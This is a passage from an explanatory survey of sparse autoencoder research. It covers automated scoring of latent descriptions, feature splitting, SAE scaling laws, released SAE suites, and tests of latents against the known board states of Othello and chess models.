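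1. They took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, recorded the latent's strength on every token and rescaled the strengths to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. They gave GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the strongest activations and asked it when the latent turns on.
3. They gave GPT-4's description to GPT-3.5, which estimated the latent's strength on each token of ten other fragments. Five of these activated the latent strongly and five were random.
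4. They calculated the correlation between the estimates and the real strengths. This was the latent's score.

A perfect description would score 1. The descriptions of the first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The description that scored 0.55 was words beginning with "w". The one that scored −0.11 was "actions performed by a subject or object", which is vague enough to fit almost any sentence.

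A low score can also come from a bad description of a good latent. An early account of the work, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, describes a latent that scored 0.38 with the description "the dollar sign symbol, which represents amounts in financial data". In a passage listing prices of £5.99, €6.99 and $9.99, its strength was 5.5 on the pound sign, 3.7 on the euro sign, 4.9 on the dollar sign and zero elsewhere. Estimates that are high for the dollar sign and zero for everything else correlate at 0.55 with those strengths, while estimates that are equally high for all three currency signs correlate at 0.98. The latent is easy to understand, but GPT-4 described it too narrowly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* objects to automated scores in general because they mix the quality of the description with the interpretability of the latent, and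 it proposes ways to measure interpretability without a written description.

Descriptions that are too broad can score too well. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" got a high score. In a procedure like the one above, half the test fragments are chosen because they activate the unit, and the random half will rarely contain "stop", so the test rarely exposes the description's errors. In ordinary text, the description would be wrong about every "stop" that does not follow "don't" or "can't". In the terms used for probes, the score depends mostly on recall and too little on precision. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because their latents become rarer and more specific.

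Cunningham and colleagues checked for part of this by scoring latents on random fragments alone. The scores fell considerably, although SAE latents still did better than the alternatives, especially in early layers.

Bricken and colleagues used Claude for automated interpretation and also tested the latents' effects. Claude described each latent from the text that activated it, then used the description to predict whether the latent would make a given token more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The score is modest, but the test is more demanding because Claude had to predict effects it had not seen when it wrote the descriptions.

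EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that its automated interpretation pipeline could describe 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for $1,300 using the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It also found that language models' descriptions were similar to those written by people.

### Latents compared with other sets of directions

Comparing latents with neurons is a weak test of interpretability. Cunningham and colleagues compared their latents with random directions, the individual coordinates of the residual stream, and directions from two older methods that also need no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions along which the distribution of values is as far as possible from a bell curve. The language models were Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M,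 whose activations have 512 and 1,024 numbers.

In the early layers, SAE latents had much higher automated scores than the alternatives. By layer 4 their scores were level with ICA's, and in the final layer they were hardly better than those of the other methods. SAEs may work less well in later layers. The scoring may also underrate late latents, since many of these are easiest to understand by their effect on the next token, which GPT-4 was not given.

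Dictionaries with fewer latents than the activation has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. These smaller dictionaries cannot contain more features than there are dimensions, so easily described latents alone are not evidence for superposition. The larger dictionaries were more useful because they reconstructed the activations more accurately.

Their other main experiment was about behaviour. The sentence "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" should end with "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues wanted to know how few latents they had to change to make the model respond as if the other person were Vanessa. They ran the model on a version of the sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob and saved the strength of every latent. Then they ran it on the original sentence and replaced the strengths of a chosen set F of latents with the saved ones:

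x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ, summed over the latents j in F

Here cⱼ is a latent's strength in the original sentence, c̄ⱼ is its strength in the Vanessa sentence, and fⱼ is its direction. The part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct stays unchanged. They measured how far the resulting predictions were from those for the Vanessa sentence, and used a search algorithm to choose which latents to replace first.

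In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, replacing SAE latents brought the predictions closer to the target with fewer and smaller changes than replacing PCA directions. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so sparsity seems to have concentrated the behaviour in a few latents. But sparser dictionaries reconstruct less of the activation, and they could not bring the predictions as close to the target, however many latents the researchers replaced.

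This is better evidence that the model uses the latents than any description would be, at least for one narrow task. But the researchers had to know what to look for. They chose the behaviour and wrote the contrasting sentences, and the search algorithm used the desired predictions to pick the latents.

### Feature splitting and agreement between models

Larger dictionaries often divide one latent into several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

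Two of the three latents were simple: one turns on mostly for letters and the other for digits. They predict nearly the same tokens, except that the digit latent makes another digit much less likely. This is because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a token with a single digit is never followed by another digit. The third latent was puzzling until the researchers noticed that it was especially strong on "ICAgICAg", which is six spaces written in base64. It turns on for base64 that decodes into readable text. Probably no one would have thought to label examples of this kind of base64 and train a probe on them.

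Latents in a small dictionary may both split and merge in a larger one, so splitting does not follow a neat hierarchy. Bricken and colleagues suggest that an unlimited dictionary would contain an ideal set of very specific features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one or two latents. But the sparsity objective can reward over-specific latents even when the model has no matching features, so splitting alone does not show that the model makes the finer distinctions.

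The latents' effects on the model's output are better evidence. One dictionary had a general latent for "the" in mathematical writing, which made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. A larger dictionary had a latent for "the" in machine learning writing, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. The dictionaries were not trained to produce such effects, so the match between the text that activates a latent and the words it makes more likely suggests that the model itself makes the distinction.

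To test whether another model would give the same latents, Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer on the same text with a different random starting point, then trained an SAE on it. For each latent in the first dictionary, they found the latent in the second with the most similar activity. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons in the same way. The Arabic latent and its counterpart had a correlation of 0.91.

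Latents that turn on together can have different effects across the vocabulary. The two Arabic latents' effects had a correlation of 0.23. The most extreme pair turned on for "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Their activity had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects were negatively correlated. Both latents strongly predicted the full stop that comes next, and differed only in small effects on tokens that were already very unlikely. When the researchers counted only effects on the tokens that actually came next, latents with similar activity usually had similar effects.

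This agreement makes it unlikely that the latents are accidents of one training run. It is weaker evidence that they reflect the model rather than the text, because both transformers had the same design and learned from the same data, so a pattern in the data could appear in both dictionaries. Experiments on networks with random weights test that possibility more directly.

### Scaling laws for GPT-4

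Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, on activations from 40 billion tokens of text. To choose sizes in advance, they trained many smaller SAEs on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the reconstruction error with n latents in total and k active at once:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Always outputting the average activation would give an error of 1. With 32 active latents, the formula gives an error of 0.42 for a dictionary of 131,072 latents and 0.36 for one eight times as large. The second term does not depend on n, so the error would never fall below 0.20 however large the dictionary became. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowers this limit only to 0.18.

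That limit matters for anyone hoping for a complete list of features. The researchers had not expected to need the second term, but it made the formula fit much better. They suggest that activations may contain structure other than sparse sums of directions, or unstructured noise. They cannot tell which from a fitted curve, and extrapolating the curve to very large dictionaries is also risky.

Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens an SAE needed grew roughly as the dictionary size to the power 0.65, so doubling the dictionary required about 57% more tokens. The researchers trained the largest SAE on fewer tokens than this because they lacked the computing power to train it fully.

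### Four ways to grade a dictionary

Gao and colleagues evaluated their SAEs in four ways besides reconstruction error, because a low error does not make latents meaningful. One test measured how much worse the language model predicted text when reconstructions replaced its activations.

The second measure used 61 labelled yes-or-no tasks, on properties such as sentiment and the language of a text. For each task, they fitted a tiny probe to every latent:

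p = σ(wzᵢ + b)

Each probe takes a single number as input, zᵢ, the value of latent i before the SAE sets any latents to zero. Only the latent that predicts the labels best is kept. Unlike an ordinary linear probe, which can learn any direction, this probe is limited to the directions in the SAE's dictionary and learns only a scale and an offset.

The scores improved as the SAE trained, although its training used no labels, and the best latents beat the best single coordinates of the residual stream. That comparison favors SAEs, because there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to match a concept, and GPT-2 small has only 768 of them, while a dictionary offers many more candidates. The larger drawback is that the test uses supervised probing to evaluate an unsupervised method, so a dictionary gets credit only for properties that someone thought to include. The researchers acknowledge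 that this relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. On OthelloGPT, the same kind of test with labels for black and white discs would give a low score to an SAE that had correctly found "mine" and "yours".

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, rely on labels more openly. For a specific task, they propose comparing an SAE with a dictionary that researchers build from concepts they already know are relevant. This gives a clear standard, but only for tasks researchers already understand fairly well.

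The third measure was whether a latent has a simple explanation. To test precision with little compute, Gao and colleagues replaced English descriptions with patterns of tokens. They started from a passage that turned a latent on, removed tokens from the beginning for as long as the latent kept at least half its strength, then checked which of the remaining tokens could be replaced with any token. One latent's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. The second latent may still have a clear meaning, because a pattern of tokens cannot capture anything very abstract.

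The last measure was how narrowly each latent affects the output. They removed one latent at a time, recorded the change in every vocabulary token's score at that position and later ones, and computed

(sum of the sizes of the changes)² / (sum of the squared changes)

This measure acts as a count of the scores affected. If a removal changes three scores equally and leaves the rest alone, it gives 3² / 3 = 3. For GPT-2 small, removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of all the scores, compared with 60% for removing a coordinate of the residual stream. This is a clear improvement, but removing a latent still affects the equivalent of thousands of tokens' scores.

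All four measures generally improved as dictionaries grew. Reducing sparsity by allowing more latents to be active improved the probe scores and narrowed the effects on the output, but made the latents harder to explain with token patterns. The choice of SAE therefore depends on whether the goal is readable latents or latents that match labelled tasks.

The researchers found most GPT-2 latents interpretable even in randomly chosen examples. GPT-4 had more sophisticated latents, including some that responded to the same concept in several languages and one for rings, a structure in abstract algebra. But in random examples, a large fraction of the activations of GPT-4's latents did not fit a single meaning, so GPT-4 remained harder to interpret than the one-layer transformer.

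### Rare concepts and missing latents

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. A San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also had latents for concepts missing from the smallest, such as earthquakes.

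To find out which concepts get latents, they searched for latents for 100–200 words in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. Whether a concept had a latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. A dictionary with N live latents had an even chance of including a concept that made up slightly less than 1/N of that text. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so it had an even chance of including a concept slightly rarer than one token in 12 million. By this rule, finding a latent for something that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents.

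Many things that a language model can recall are rarer than the threshold for getting their own latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, so a missing latent does not show that the model lacks the information. The other boroughs may be represented by combinations of latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City, even if it had no latent of its own.

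Some of these latents bear more directly on whether language models represent the world or only words. One turns on for the Golden Gate Bridge, and not only when the bridge is described in English. When the researchers tried the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, this latent was the strongest on average in each language. It also turned on for pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text.

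The researchers tested another latent by writing their own inputs. It activated on a misspelled variable name in Python, then on similar bugs in C and Scheme and on division by zero, but not on misspellings in English prose. Any of these tests could have contradicted the description "errors in code", and none did, so it is more convincing than a description that merely fits the examples it was based on. The researchers still did not claim that the latent covers all code errors. To measure how often a latent fails to activate when its concept is present, they would need an unbiased collection of texts about that concept, which is hard to produce for abstract concepts.

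### Goodfire's Llama SAEs and the current open suites

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet are closed models, so outsiders could look at some of their latents but could not experiment on the models. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, chose an open model instead. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (September 2024) describes an SAE for layer 19 of the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a public demo that let people adjust the SAE's latents.

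Goodfire trained the SAE on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million real conversations with chatbots. SAEs trained on web text also had interesting latents, but these were less useful for chat. Goodfire suspected that many latents that influence a chat model turn on at the special tokens that structure a conversation, which web text does not contain. Mixing chat data with other text gave more varied latents, but also more dead ones.

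Claude wrote the descriptions. To score each one, a language model had to use it to tell a passage that activated the latent from one that did not. In a harder version, meant to distinguish latents with very similar descriptions, the model had to pick the right passage from four. This test catches descriptions that are too broad, such as "stop" for a latent that responds to "don't stop", as long as the wrong passages come from a similar latent.

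Many of the latents that most influenced the model's output were hard to describe. They turned on at special tokens or punctuation, and Claude tended to describe them as being about those tokens. Goodfire thought they were more likely to store information about the preceding text. Claude's descriptions could score well because they correctly predicted where the latents turned on, but still be wrong about what the latents represented.

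Reading the latents was also a poor guide to which ones the model uses. Adjusting some latents reliably changed the model's behaviour, while adjusting others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Goodfire suggested that the model may spread some features over several layers, so an SAE on one layer would capture only part of each.

In December 2024 Goodfire extended the work to a much larger model. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) state that their SAEs capture only a fraction of the model's computation, and that nobody yet knew whether the cause was something ordinary or a basic limit of the method. They also removed harmful and dead latents before release, about 3.5% of the dictionary for the 70B model and about 30% of the one for Llama 3.1 8B, so the public tools did not show every latent. In January 2025 Goodfire made the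 SAEs available for researchers to download (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). By February 2026 it had retired both the demo and the online service for developers.

Researchers studying latents today are more likely to start from a large open suite. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces one for Qwen3 chat models and compares it with other suites.

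| Suite | Language models | Where the SAEs read activations | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Public |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Private |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | Private |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | Chat versions of Qwen3 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Public |

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven models, the largest with 35 billion parameters, using dictionaries of about 32,000 to 128,000 latents. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its dictionaries have up to about a million latents, with average L0 targets from 10 to 150, and each SAE has a second version adapted to the chat model. Google DeepMind (2025) released the suite that December and reported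 storing about 110 petabytes of data to produce it.

Gemma Scope 2 also goes beyond ordinary SAEs to address the weaknesses of reading one layer at a time. It includes transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input using a few active latents, so the latents describe a step in the model's computation as well as the result. Other dictionaries cover several layers at once to catch features spread across them. McDougall and colleagues also trained a few SAEs further with an extra loss term that penalises changes to the model's predictions, which favours latents that matter to the output. For one combination of size and sparsity at selected layers, they released several versions with different random starting points, so anyone can check which latents appear in every version.

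These suites make it much easier to find and test a latent, but the SAEs still reconstruct activations incompletely. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the reconstruction error of 44 released SAEs. Two of them, from the original Gemma Scope, read layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B and have about 16,000 latents each. The one with an L0 of 38 left 22.6% of the activation variance unexplained, and the one with an L0 of 76 left 18.6%.

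## Checking latents against the known state of a game

Nobody can say how many of GPT-4's features an SAE has found, because there is no full list of them. We can get much closer to such a list for a model trained on a board game, because a program can track the contents of every square and linear probes have already read those contents from OthelloGPT's activations as "mine", "yours" or "empty". If SAEs work as hoped, some of their latents should each correspond to one of these states on a specific square.

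### Nine properties out of 180

Robert Huben, a co-author of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, ran this test in 2024. Huben trained a new copy of OthelloGPT, then trained linear probes on its activations after layer 6. Each of the 64 squares has three possible contents, which made 192 properties to find. The probes detected 180 of them with an AUROC above 0.9. The other 12 belonged to the four central squares, which already hold discs when the game starts.

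The SAE had 1,024 latents and was trained on activations from 100,000 games. Huben scored every latent as a detector of every property. Only nine properties had a latent with an AUROC above 0.9, and all nine were of the form "this square is empty". The best latent for detecting whose disc was on a square reached 0.86, on a corner square, where discs never change colour. The best score away from the corners was 0.83.

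The nine successes are also the least interesting properties on the list, because the moves alone show which squares are empty, without any model of the board. The SAE missed the part of the board state that depends on flips. Ten SAEs with different random starting points tended to find the same few squares, mostly in the corners and in the ring around the centre, so bad luck in training does not explain the result.

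The experiment had weaknesses. Huben's OthelloGPT learned from 640,000 games instead of 20 million, and 5% of its predicted moves were illegal, compared with 0.01% for the original. Probes also had more trouble reading its board, getting about 10% of squares wrong. The SAE was small, used the same weights in its encoder and decoder, and was not very sparse, with about 122 latents active at a time. Using separate encoder and decoder weights and activations from an earlier layer raised the number of board features found from 9 to 33. The weak language model probably mattered less, since another group of researchers reported very similar results from SAEs of several sizes on the original OthelloGPT.

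Joseph Bloom, who also trains SAEs, objected to the test. "You don't get to pick the ontology", he wrote, meaning that researchers cannot decide in advance which categories a model uses. A probe may be able to read a property from the activations even if that property is not one of the units the model computes with. Bloom also expected the sparsity penalty to favour latents for combinations of properties. If the model represents a property A, the SAE may learn one latent for "A and B" and another for "A without B", but none for A alone. He pointed out that this could be tested, because groups of latents should then identify the contents of a square even where no single latent does.

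Huben had already found such a latent. It was a poor detector of any one square, but it activated strongly when all five squares from F2 to F6 held white discs, and less strongly when E2 to E6 did. Still, Huben's reply to the objection is hard to dismiss. If a model has some representations that people would understand and others that they would not, an SAE could find many interpretable latents and still miss the ones people most wanted to find.

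### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced p-annealing in the same paper, tested single latents and groups of latents separately. They trained more than 500 SAEs each on the original OthelloGPT and on a chess model with the same architecture. The chess model learned from 16 million human games, written in standard notation such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and 99.8% of its moves were legal. Each SAE had 4,096 or 8,192 latents.

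Their list of properties had 128 entries for Othello (two kinds of disc on 64 squares) and 768 for chess (twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares). To use a latent as a yes-or-no detector, they counted it as on when its strength exceeded a fraction t of the highest value it ever took. Coverage measures how well the best single latent detects each property:

coverage = average over all properties g of [the highest F1 that any one latent achieves for g]

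They tried values of t from 0 to 0.9 and kept the best result. A dictionary with a perfect detector for every property would score 1.

Board reconstruction uses all the latents together.

1. Run the model on 1,000 games with known boards. For each latent, list every property that is true at least 95% of the time when the latent is on.
2. In a new game, see which latents are on and mark every property on their lists as true. Mark all other properties as false.
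3. Compare this predicted board with the real one and compute F1. Average the result over positions from another 1,000 games.

The best scores were as follows.

| Score | SAE on a network with random weights | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

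For the SAEs on trained models, reconstruction is far higher than coverage. This can happen when several latents split a property between them. For example, suppose d3 holds one of my discs in 200 positions. One latent is on in the 100 where e3 is also mine, and another is on in the other 100. Neither is on when d3 is not mine. Each latent has precision 1 and recall 0.5, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67, which is the coverage score for this property. Reconstruction marks d3 as mine whenever either latent is on, which is always correct, so its F1 is 1. If ten latents shared the 200 positions equally, coverage would fall to 0.18 and reconstruction would still be 1.

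Karvonen and colleagues found many latents like this in chess, including some for configurations such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. Such a latent has high precision but low recall for each square. Bloom had predicted this, and it helps explain Huben's result. A latent that is on in half of the cases where a property holds, and never when it doesn't, has an AUROC of 0.75, so Huben would not have counted it.

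Reconstruction better shows whether an SAE has kept the information about the board, while coverage is closer to measuring what researchers originally hoped for, a dictionary in which each entry stands for one property. With a coverage of about 0.5, someone reading the latents one at a time would mostly find fragments and combinations of squares, and would have to put them together to recover the board.

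The coverage figure for Othello is uncertain. Cao and colleagues reused the evaluation and found that coverage in their version could not exceed 0.667, because the average included 64 "empty" properties that always scored zero. The original paper's definition includes only the 128 properties for discs, so the ceiling may not apply there. But the random network's score of 0.27 is oddly low under that definition, because each property is true in roughly a quarter of positions on average, and even a latent that was always on would have an F1 of about 0.4. If the same ceiling does apply, a coverage of 0.52 corresponds to about 0.78 over the disc properties alone. The chess scores also differ within the paper by Karvonen and colleagues, where a second table gives 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

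### Where labels enter, and what the random network rules out

The SAEs in this experiment trained without labels, but computing the reconstruction score requires labels. The 1,000 labelled games determine which latents count as evidence for which squares. Without them, we could list the active latents but not reconstruct the board. Matching latents to squares this way relies on labels less than training a probe does, because it fits no weights and only checks how often each latent is right. The second set of 1,000 games guards against latents that matched a property by chance.

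Earlier work with probes also led Karvonen and colleagues to use only activations from just before white's move, so that white pieces were always "mine" and black pieces always "yours". If they had mixed both players' turns and labelled pieces by colour, many good latents would have looked bad, as the first linear probes on OthelloGPT did. The latents followed the model's point of view. One turned on for a knight on e2 when black was to move and for a knight on e7 when white was to move. The two cases are mirror images, and both could be described as an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank.

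The selection of SAEs also relied on labels, since the scores in the table are the best from hundreds of SAEs. The choice matters a great deal, as reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94 when Cao and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on OthelloGPT at similar sparsity. A researcher without labelled boards would have to choose by measures such as L0 and loss recovered. These help somewhat, because Karvonen and colleagues found the best board scores where an SAE kept most of the model's performance with few active latents. But the same measures showed no difference between dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 latents, although the larger ones scored better on both coverage and reconstruction.

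The SAEs on random weights are a control for what the dictionary and the labels could achieve by themselves. Their network has the same architecture as the trained models and receives the same games. Their reconstruction scores are only 0.01 and 0.08, which shows that the SAEs on the trained models score higher because of something those models learned.

To keep this control informative, Karvonen and colleagues did not score pieces on their starting squares. Most pieces are still on those squares early in a chess game, so the move number alone predicts much of the board. An SAE on the chess model's first layer, where probes find very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.01 with the starting squares excluded and 0.52 with them included.

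They also tested chess concepts that depend on more than the contents of one square, such as pins, where a piece cannot move without exposing its king, and forks, where one piece attacks two or more others.

| Is it true of the player to move? | Linear probe | SAE reconstruction | SAE reconstruction, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
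| Can give check next move | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Has a pinned piece | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The score of 0.97 for the queen means little, because an SAE on the random network does almost as well. Players tend to lose their queens as the game goes on, so the move number is a good predictor of whether a queen is still on the board. For check, the random network scores zero, but that gap isn't enough to show that the trained model has computed anything about the board. Chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, so the trained model could score 1.00 by carrying forward one recent character, which a random network may fail to do.

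Recognizing pins and forks requires knowledge of the board, and the SAEs scored much lower on these concepts than the probes, which reached only about 0.67. Some latents still seemed to respond to such concepts. One turned on when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood. A few latents like this can exist even when average scores are low, just as a striking latent in GPT-4 does not show how complete its dictionary is.

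### The claim that latents are more disentangled

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) were more favourable to SAEs in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*. They compared SAEs with linear probes on OthelloGPT and concluded that SAEs give more robust and "disentangled" results, while probes mostly find whatever helps with classification. A disentangled latent would respond to only one property.

For disc colour, they trained SAEs with ten random seeds. They took the 50 best latents with an AUROC above 0.7 from each SAE and counted how often each square appeared among them. The resulting maps had clear patterns, with corners and edges prominent in layer 1 and central squares in layers 2 and 4. The maps for the probes looked more scattered.

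An AUROC of 0.7 is a low threshold. A latent that is on in 75% of the positions where a square is mine and in 30% of the others has an AUROC of 0.725, so it passes. But if the square is mine a quarter of the time, it is not mine in more than half of the positions where the latent is on. A map made from such latents shows which squares the latents are related to, but not that each latent represents one square.

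The two sets of maps also measure different things. For the probes, Du and colleagues counted neurons in the transformer's MLPs whose weights had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the probe's direction for "mine". A scattered map therefore shows that many neurons contribute to each square, not that the probe's direction mixes squares together. Each probe direction is trained for one square, and on the original OthelloGPT such probes are right more than 99% of the time. The probes are clearly better than the autoencoder's latents at matching one direction to one property of the board.

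Their other result concerns stability, which earlier Othello studies had not examined. A disc is stable if no later move can flip it. Du and colleagues labelled the stable discs in 104,000 positions and looked for latents with an AUROC above 0.8. They found most of them in layers 2 to 4. The highest scores in layer 2, about 0.95, were for corners. Every disc in a corner is stable, so a latent that detects an occupied corner would get the same score. It would also do fairly well on the neighbouring edge squares, because an edge disc counted as stable only if it was next to another stable disc. One latent fit this pattern, scoring 0.95 for a corner and between 0.86 and 0.91 for the next four squares along its edge.

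The layers also differed between the two training runs. In the first run, of the two latents that matched the most squares, one did so in layers 4 to 6 and the other in layers 2 to 3. In the second, the top two did so in layers 3 to 5 and layers 4 to 8. Du and colleagues acknowledge this variation and suggest that their stability latents may be combinations of simpler latents for edges and corners, which seems the more likely reading.

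### How latents change from early to late layers

In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained a smaller Othello transformer with six layers and 128-dimensional activations. They trained an SAE on the output of every attention layer and every MLP, so each latent describes what one component adds to the residual stream.

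In the first layer, many latents represented the latest move, and some also represented the direction in which it flipped a disc. Latents for "mine" and "yours" appeared in the middle layers. In the last layer, the attention output had latents for empty squares, and the MLP had latents for legal moves, which directly raised the probability of those moves. This order makes sense because the model has to turn a list of moves into a board and then the board into a list of legal moves.

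He and colleagues report that their dictionaries contain all the types of feature that probes had found. This need not contradict Huben's result, because one latent for one square is enough to establish a type, and they do not report how many squares had latents. About 75% of the latents in each dictionary were dead. They interpreted the rest from the 2,048 positions that activated each one most strongly, which does not show how a latent behaves when it is weakly active.

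The latents were more useful for following a calculation through the network, which He et al. did by working out how much each earlier latent contributed to a later one. In one game, a latent in the second layer's MLP turned on when white flipped a black disc. Its three largest contributors were first-layer attention latents for three moves along the same line. The attention heads had also added information about whose discs these were. The MLP then acted as an "and" gate, turning the latent on when white, black and white discs lay in a row.

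A second example shows how the model can handle the switch in viewpoint at every move. If nobody has flipped it, a disc that was "mine" two moves ago is still "mine", but a disc that was "mine" on the previous move is now "yours" because it belongs to the other player. One attention head seemed to copy information from the player's own earlier moves, while another seemed to copy it from the opponent's moves and reverse the ownership. A probe on one layer can read the resulting board but not the steps that produced it. These examples are case studies of particular positions, and He and colleagues do not claim that the whole model works this way.

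Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, measured the trend across layers more systematically in a six-layer transformer that plays Othello on a 6-by-6 board. Zhang trained the SAEs to preserve the transformer's predictions with as few active latents as possible, rather than to reconstruct its activations. This should favour latents that the model uses.

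To describe the latents, Zhang prepared about 700 yes-or-no statements about the game, such as whether a square is occupied or whether the last move flipped a particular disc. Zhang then trained a decision tree for each latent to predict from these statements when the latent would be on. A tree with an F1 score above 0.99 describes its latent almost perfectly.

| Layer | Latents tested | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
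|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 617 | 35.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 714 | 28.2% | 61% |
| 3 | 663 | 20.7% | 64% |
| 4 | 351 | 15.4% | 64% |
| 5 | 460 | 10.2% | 59% |
| 6 | 4,108 | 6.8% | 43% |

Over the first five layers, the accuracy of a linear probe for the board rose from 79% to 98%, while the share of latents with an almost perfect description fell by more than two-thirds. The probe was therefore most accurate at a layer where few latents had a precise description.

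Zhang concludes that the latents become less interpretable with depth, but this depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, the interpretable share rises at first and falls clearly only in the last layer. Many of the best-described latents are also very simple. Zhang's examples from the first four layers include several that stay active until somebody plays on a particular square, so they again track whether a square is empty. Part of the decline may occur because latents in deeper layers represent facts about the board rather than the input, and these take longer rules to describe.

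The decision trees can use only the statements they are given. Zhang found that the list lacked adequate statements for 13–20% of the latents tested, and that this was a bigger obstacle than the simplicity of the trees. The list fell short even though the game's rules are fully known. Some of those latents may represent something real that nobody thought to list, and others may be by-products of training, but a low F1 does not distinguish between the two.

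### From the board to the rules

All these tests check whether latents match the board at one moment. A game also has dynamics, the rules by which one state leads to the next. Vafa and colleagues (2024) argued that a model can predict legal moves well without representing those rules coherently.

Their argument relies on the fact that legal moves in Othello depend only on the current board and whose turn it is. If two openings lead to the same board with the same player to move, the same continuations are legal, so a model that tracked the board properly would treat the two games alike from then on. The OthelloGPT trained on championship games failed this test. According to Cao and colleagues, it also produced mostly invalid games when Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games did better. Du and colleagues mention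 the same pattern in other tasks, where models trained on random walks sometimes built better world models than those trained on real data.

This objection applies to latents as much as to probes. Coverage and reconstruction are measured on ordinary games, where a representation that depends on familiar sequences can look the same as one that follows the rules. The risk is greater for the chess model, which learned from human games with common openings, than for an Othello model trained on random play.

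A correct board also doesn't show how the model computed it. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) accept that probes can read the board and that editing it changes the predicted moves, but point out that the steps in between are poorly understood. Their title suggests that the model may combine many narrow rules, each for a few squares, instead of using one general procedure. These rules could give the right board in most games and fail in unusual ones.

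Cao and colleagues had the OthelloGPT trained on random games play 1,000 games by sampling from its own predictions, and 885 were legal from beginning to end, which works out to roughly one illegal move in every 500. They also took 1,000 positions in which one legal move flipped exactly one disc and another left that disc alone, and compared a board probe's readings for the disc after each move. The readings differed greatly, in the direction the rules require. So this model's represented board changes with the moves as it should, at least in positions like those it trained on.

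Their main question was whether illegal moves leave a trace in the activations. They took real games, replaced one move with an illegal one and kept the rest of the game as it was. With labelled examples, a linear probe distinguished illegal moves from legal ones with an AUROC of 0.94. They then built a detector that does not train on examples of illegal moves. It starts from the step length, the distance between the activations at consecutive moves:

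d_t = ‖z_t − z_(t−1)‖

Step lengths vary over the course of a game, so the detector compares each with the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t for the same move number in legal games:

g_t = −(d_t − μ_t) / σ_t

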